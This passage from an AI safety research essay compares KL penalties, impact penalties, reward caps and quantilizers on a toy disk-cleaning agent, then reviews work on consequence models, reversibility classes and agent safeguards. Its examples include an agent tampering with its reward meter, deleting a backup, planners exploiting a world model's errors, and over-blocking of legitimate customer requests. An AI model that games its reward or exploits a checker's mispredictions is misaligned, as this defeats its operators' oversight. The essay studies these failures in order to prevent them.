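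Capping the reward, as *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* recommends, works much better. If the company needs only as much space as the cache provides, it can cap the score at 5. With both penalties and this cap, the agent clears the cache in 99.6% of runs, deletes the backup in about one run in 265,000, and tampers in about one run in 60 million.

Both penalties are still needed with the cap. Without the impact penalty, the agent would still delete the backup in 8% of runs. The KL penalty gives the agent a reason to clear the cache rather than tamper with the meter, since both would otherwise earn the same five points. The cap also requires the company to know how much is enough, which is easy for disk space and much harder for a task such as finding a drug.

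### Adding an impact penalty changes the reference

Simply subtracting both penalties has a useful interpretation. If I(y) is the impact of response y and λ is the strength of the impact penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \Big[\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{-\lambda I(y)/\beta}\Big]\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The expression in square brackets is a new reference policy in which high-impact responses are rarer. Adding an impact penalty is therefore the same as penalising divergence from this more careful policy. In the example, the more careful policy deletes the backup about twice in a million runs instead of once in 20. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* suggests thinking of an impact penalty as prior knowledge, which is exactly how the penalty works here.

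This helps with the main weakness of a KL penalty, which is that the reference policy may itself behave badly. It doesn't help with harms that the impact measure overlooks, because the new reference is as likely to cause them as the old one was.

### Comparing outcomes instead of texts

Another approach is to apply the KL penalty to the state the agent leaves behind. Plans A and B leave the server in the same state, so the penalty would no longer discourage Latin. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar penalty on the states a policy visits.

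By itself, this change fixes only plan B. The reference loses the backup in 5% of runs whether we count texts or outcomes, so the best policy still loses it in 81%. Ignoring wording altogether also removes the original purpose of the penalty, which was to keep the text readable. A better version sets separate prices for outcomes and wording:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] \;-\; \beta_o\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{outcomes}) \;-\; \beta_w\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{wording given the outcome})\big]$$

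Suppose the company adds one point for a Latin log. With a single β of 1, only about five in a million cache-clearing runs would produce a Latin log. With β_w at 0.05 and β_o still at 1, 99.9% would, and the penalty on what the agent does to the server would be as strict as before.

The ordinary penalty comes closer to doing the reverse. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) splits the token-level penalty for a run into one term for each decision and one for each token of text the model writes along the way. If the terms are similar in size and the agent writes 300 tokens for each decision, the text contributes 300 times as much to the penalty as the decisions do. The terms may differ in size, but the sum still contains many more terms for text than for decisions.

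### Weighting steps by what is at stake

Developers could also vary the penalty per nat by step, making it small while the agent writes its log and large when the agent is about to run a command that can delete files. This is easy to add to existing training code, provided something identifies the dangerous steps.

The weight applies to every option at a step, so it keeps the agent close to the reference without making it safer than the reference. If we drop the impact penalty and raise β for the choice of plan from 1 to 2, the agent deletes the backup in 37% of runs instead of 81%. At β = 10 it does so in 8% of runs, and further increases only bring the rate closer to the reference's 5%. The weight works much better against tampering, which falls to 0.002% at β = 2 because the reference almost never tampers.

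Existing methods weight tokens for purposes other than measuring impact. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) applies a stricter penalty to the tokens that matter most for the reward, on the grounds that these are the most prone to reward hacking. Some of these tokens also matter in the world, such as the name of the deleted folder, which affects both the score and the company. But a token can have a large effect on the score and little effect on anything else.

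*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weights the KL penalty at each step by the reference model's confidence, so that the new policy can explore where that confidence is low. This weighting outperformed the standard penalty when small models learned to add long numbers. The same rule would be bad for an agent with access to a server, because the penalty would be weakest at a step where the reference model gives similar probabilities to deleting a folder and leaving it alone.

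### A quantilizer built from impact scores

A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution to sample from, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where such distributions come from. In a 2019 exchange on an AI safety forum, a commenter noted that a model that predicts a person's behaviour very well may assign almost all the probability to one action, which leaves a quantilizer nothing to choose from. One reply suggested varying irrelevant details, such as the order of a list of options, and predicting what the person would do in each case.

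Another reply proposed building the distribution from impact scores instead, with each action's weight depending on its attainable utility penalty. This would produce a mild, low-impact agent without a complicated model of people. Someone then asked what advantage this would have over ordinary reinforcement learning with the same penalty. The proposer answered that the algorithm would also be mild internally, which might prevent problems with optimisers that arise inside a trained system, but admitted they had not thought much further about how the agent would behave.

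The table uses the disk-space example to compare 10% quantilizers that start from three different distributions. Assume that the distribution built from impact scores alone gives equal weight to every plan with no measured impact.

| Starting distribution | Clears the cache | Deletes the backup | Tampers with the meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 50% | 50% | 0.00001% |
| Impact scores alone | 0% | 0% | 100% |
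| Reference reweighted by impact | 99.998% | 0.002% | 0.00001% |

The proposal as stated fails badly. With impact scores alone, tampering is as likely as clearing the cache, and the quantilizer then picks whichever of the two scores higher. The proposal also needs some measure of what is normal, because there may be countless strange plans with no measured impact.

Multiplying the reference by the impact weights works much better, and better than adding the two penalties did. Tampering stays at one run in ten million whether it earns 20 points or 2,000, because a quantilizer uses scores only to rank plans. This is the advantage over a plain penalty. For any hidden cost c that is never negative,

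$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quant}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[c]}{q\, Z_I}, \qquad Z_I = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{-\lambda I/\beta}\big]$$

Here Z_I is 0.95, so the reweighting raises the quantilizer's usual factor of 10 only to 10.5. The guarantee becomes weak if most of what the reference does has high impact, because Z_I is then close to zero.

The scheme still depends on good plans being common under the reference policy. If the reference cleared the cache in only 1% of runs, a 10% quantilizer would clear it in about 11%, and would free no space in most runs.

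### A model of consequences

The largest addition that combining the two would require is a prediction of what each action will do.

Some recent safeguards for agents use a language model to make this prediction. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that sets up a programming project by changing the version of Python that the whole computer uses. The project then runs, but other programs break, and fixing them may require reinstalling the system. Their safeguard predicts each proposed action's immediate result and its longer-term effect on the task, checks both against a list of safety policies, and prompts the agent to try again if the risk is too high. They report safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks. They avoid simulating many steps ahead because they consider such simulations unreliable.

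*LEANGUARD* (2026) uses a stricter check. Its rules are formal specifications in Lean, a language for writing proofs. It judges the change an action would make to the system's state, not just the form of the command, and is proven to admit an action only if the rules allow it. Both systems need someone to write the rules or policies first, although Chen and colleagues add a general one against straying from the user's goal. Looking ahead also takes time, and *DreamGuard* (2026) notes that using a language model to do it for every action can take a lot of computation.

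A model can also predict the task well but leave out information that matters for safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that a model that predicts rewards can represent two situations identically even when they differ in a fact that determines which action is safe. For instance, to predict free disk space, a model needs the size of each folder, but not which folder holds the only copy of a file.

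### Errors become targets

A more serious objection is that an agent will search for plans whose consequences the model mispredicts. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured this in planners that use a learned model of the world. The planner proposes 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 whose predicted results are closest to the goal, generates new sequences similar to those, and repeats.

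In a task that required moving through a door between two rooms, the plan succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the model's predicted results kept improving. Of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner tested, seven ended with plans that failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that had been solved earlier in the search. The model's predictions did little to distinguish the failures from the successes.

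An impact penalty calculated by such a model would have the same weakness, because a predicted impact is another number for the agent to minimise. This weakness is the best argument for keeping the KL penalty as well. Suppose the reference deletes the backup once in a million runs by a method that the consequence model wrongly predicts to be harmless. An agent with both penalties would use that method in about 0.009% of runs. But if the method made up a tenth of the reference's ordinary deletions, the agent would use it in 30% of runs. The KL penalty therefore protects well against the consequence model's errors only when the reference rarely behaves in ways that trigger them.

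In the experiments, keeping each action within the range of the training data helped in the two-room task, where the planner later lost 37% of the problems it had solved, down from 52%. It made no difference in a robot-arm task, where the share stayed at 16%. The failing plans in that task combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. A limit on divergence over whole trajectories should restrain such sequences better than a limit on each action.

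Tian and colleagues also found a partial remedy that takes little compute. A small network infers the actions that would lead from one predicted state to the next, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match. This raised success in the two-room task from 39% to 76%. The result is encouraging, but checking that a prediction is physically consistent is different from detecting that a backup is gone.

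### Describing outcomes, and two baselines

The description of outcomes has to leave out wording that affects nobody. This is easy when a program can sort the results into classes, as in *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026). Na and colleagues' penalty partly achieves this for text that no program can sort.

Agents that use tools offer a more practical route. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office in which each tool declares what it reads and what it changes. A list of these changes already describes the outcome without the agent's commentary. For the disk-space agent, the list would include the deleted folder but not the language of the log.

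But sometimes the wording is the outcome. The false tip to the Philadelphia police changed only one record in a database, and it was harmful because of what it said. A good description would have to drop the text an agent writes to itself and keep the text it sends to people. There seems to be no general method for doing this.

The two penalties also need different baselines, a competent policy for the KL penalty and a harmless course of events for the impact penalty. If the reference for a KL penalty were doing nothing, every other action would have an infinite penalty. If developers measured impact from the reference policy's usual results, losing backups would look normal if that policy often deleted them. Overman and Bayati assume that a harmless action is available at every step, which is reasonable when the agent can wait or ask but not when it is driving a car.

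### Which actions can be undone

A combined method also needs a way to tell which changes are serious. Researchers have made the most progress on determining whether somebody can undo a change. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of tool-using agents into five classes, R0 to R4. Reading a file is R0. An action is R1 only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. R2 allows a small lasting difference that the user accepts. R4 includes using any tool that the system doesn't recognise and sending content to outsiders, even if the agent can delete the message later.

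Under this scheme, a false tip to the police is R4, although none of the impact measures considered earlier detected it. The scheme would help less with the tampered meter, because the agent could restore the meter exactly if it had saved the true reading and nobody had relied on the false one. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that reversibility doesn't replace a judgement of how severe an action is.

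They classified 536 tools. About 62% were R0, but of the other 203, which could change something, 115 were R4. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample of these draft labels with AI assistance, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft labels, and most of the others were higher. Tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software, can already carry hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". Classes derived from those hints differed from the draft labels for 118 of 481 tools.

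Undoing an action can also cause damage. In one experiment, restoring a saved copy of a file erased changes that a colleague had made since. In another, dropping a newly created database table also removed a row that someone had added later, and left the database looking just as it had before the agent acted. A reversibility score that compares only the first and last states would count both as perfect recoveries.

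Evidence that such scores make agents safer is still limited. *POLAR* blocks actions it scores as too hard to undo. In tests with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks, it raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. It hurt stronger agents most, and in the retail tasks it often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers can legitimately request. One variant for the airline tasks treated no change as reversible, so it blocked nearly all of them. That variant raised the score by 0.087, versus 0.080 for the full method, so the benefit may have come mostly from blocking changes.

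Training has similar limits. Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models to propose any destructive action and wait for the user to confirm it. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's completion rate from 53% to 99% on familiar office tasks and from 74% to 83% on tasks in an unfamiliar online shop. But the habit of asking first carried over only partly to the shop, because the model had learned to associate it with particular tool names. Showing the model each tool's effects helped only a little.

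In the same experiments, penalising bad actions as well as showing good ones did no better on any of the unfamiliar tasks than showing good ones alone. Adding an impact penalty to training may therefore not produce general caution, though larger models may generalise better.

Reversibility may be more useful for deciding when to ask than for setting a penalty. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* suggests treating a high impact score as a sign that the designer should give feedback. The drawback is that these requests interrupt people. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs that involved no attack, their system would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per run. People who get that many requests may well start approving them without reading them.

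### Accounting for a whole deployment

Both penalties usually apply to a single run, but damage can build up over many. With both penalties and no cap, the disk-space agent diverges from the reference by 1.2 nats per run, or about 600 nats over 500 runs. The guarantee for rare disasters is useful only when the total divergence is small. If the company allowed one nat for the year's 500 runs, each run could diverge by 0.002 nats, and the agent could raise the share of runs in which it clears the cache only from 60% to about 63%.

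A KL budget for a whole deployment is therefore too strict to be useful here. An impact budget is more promising because the agent could clear the cache any number of times without using any of it. The company could, for example, allow a fixed number of irreversible deletions a year and require approval for any more. Waghmare and Sufi's system keeps a simple record of this kind within a session. Once the agent has read data, the system treats any tool that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

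In recorded runs where an attacker had succeeded, this version would have stopped to ask before the harmful action in all 29 cases where the researchers could identify that action. A rule that asked only before changes would have done so in 18. All 11 extra cases depended on treating web page retrieval as a possible way to leak data, so the difference reflects that choice more than keeping records in general. Nobody appears to have a tested method for adding up impact across sessions, or across many agents working for different people.

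### Caution where the reference is ignorant

The KL term also needs a reference that becomes more careful in unfamiliar situations. In the example, one run in 100 million was enough for tampering to reach 5%. The pessimistic imitator is careful enough in theory, but it is not yet practical.

An easier version of the same rule for the impact term is to assume the worst about anything unknown. Waghmare and Sufi do this when they put unrecognised tools in R4. This works for tools because a program can check whether a tool is on a list, but it is much harder to tell whether a familiar command is about to have an unfamiliar effect.

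### When the penalties conflict

The two penalties can also conflict. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) gives a short argument that some conflict is unavoidable. If the reference sometimes produces bad outputs, so does the best policy under a KL penalty. Any policy that produces fewer bad outputs must have a lower KL-penalised score, or it would itself be the best.

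In the disk-space example, the best possible score after the KL penalty is 6.2 points. The policy that also avoids impact scores only 4.5 by the same measure, but saving the backup is well worth the loss. The more often the reference does the harmful thing, the larger the impact penalty has to be. At β = 1, it must rise by 2.3 points for every tenfold increase in that frequency. An impact penalty large enough to correct a very bad reference could also stop the agent from doing useful work that changes anything.

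Developers who test a combined method should measure excessive caution as well as damage. *AgentBoundary* (2026) reports three results separately: whether the agent completed the authorised task, whether it attempted a forbidden side effect, and whether it refused when it didn't need to. A single score could make an agent that does nothing look safe, or hide a few lost backups behind a high success rate.

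### Useful work that is new

The hardest objection is that valuable work is often both unusual and high in impact. Suppose the agent could invent a way to compress the company's files that freed more space than deleting the backup, without losing any data. If this plan earned 12 points and the reference policy would produce it once in a billion runs, an agent with both penalties would use it in about two runs in a million. Capping the reward at 5 would also remove the agent's incentive to look for it.

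The reference policy is even less likely to produce the invention than to tamper with the meter. Only a prediction of consequences can tell the two apart, and that prediction might also make the invention look worse, because the invention would rewrite every file on the disk. The company could safely relax the KL penalty for this plan if the consequence model were good enough to show that nothing had been lost, but the penalty was there partly because nobody could trust the model that far.

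This matters little for routine work, because the reference policy can usually produce a good plan already. A company that wants its disk cleaned can accept an agent that never invents anything. In research, the aim is to find what nobody has tried, so both penalties would discourage much of the work people wanted from the agent. No way of combining them avoids that without a better model of consequences.
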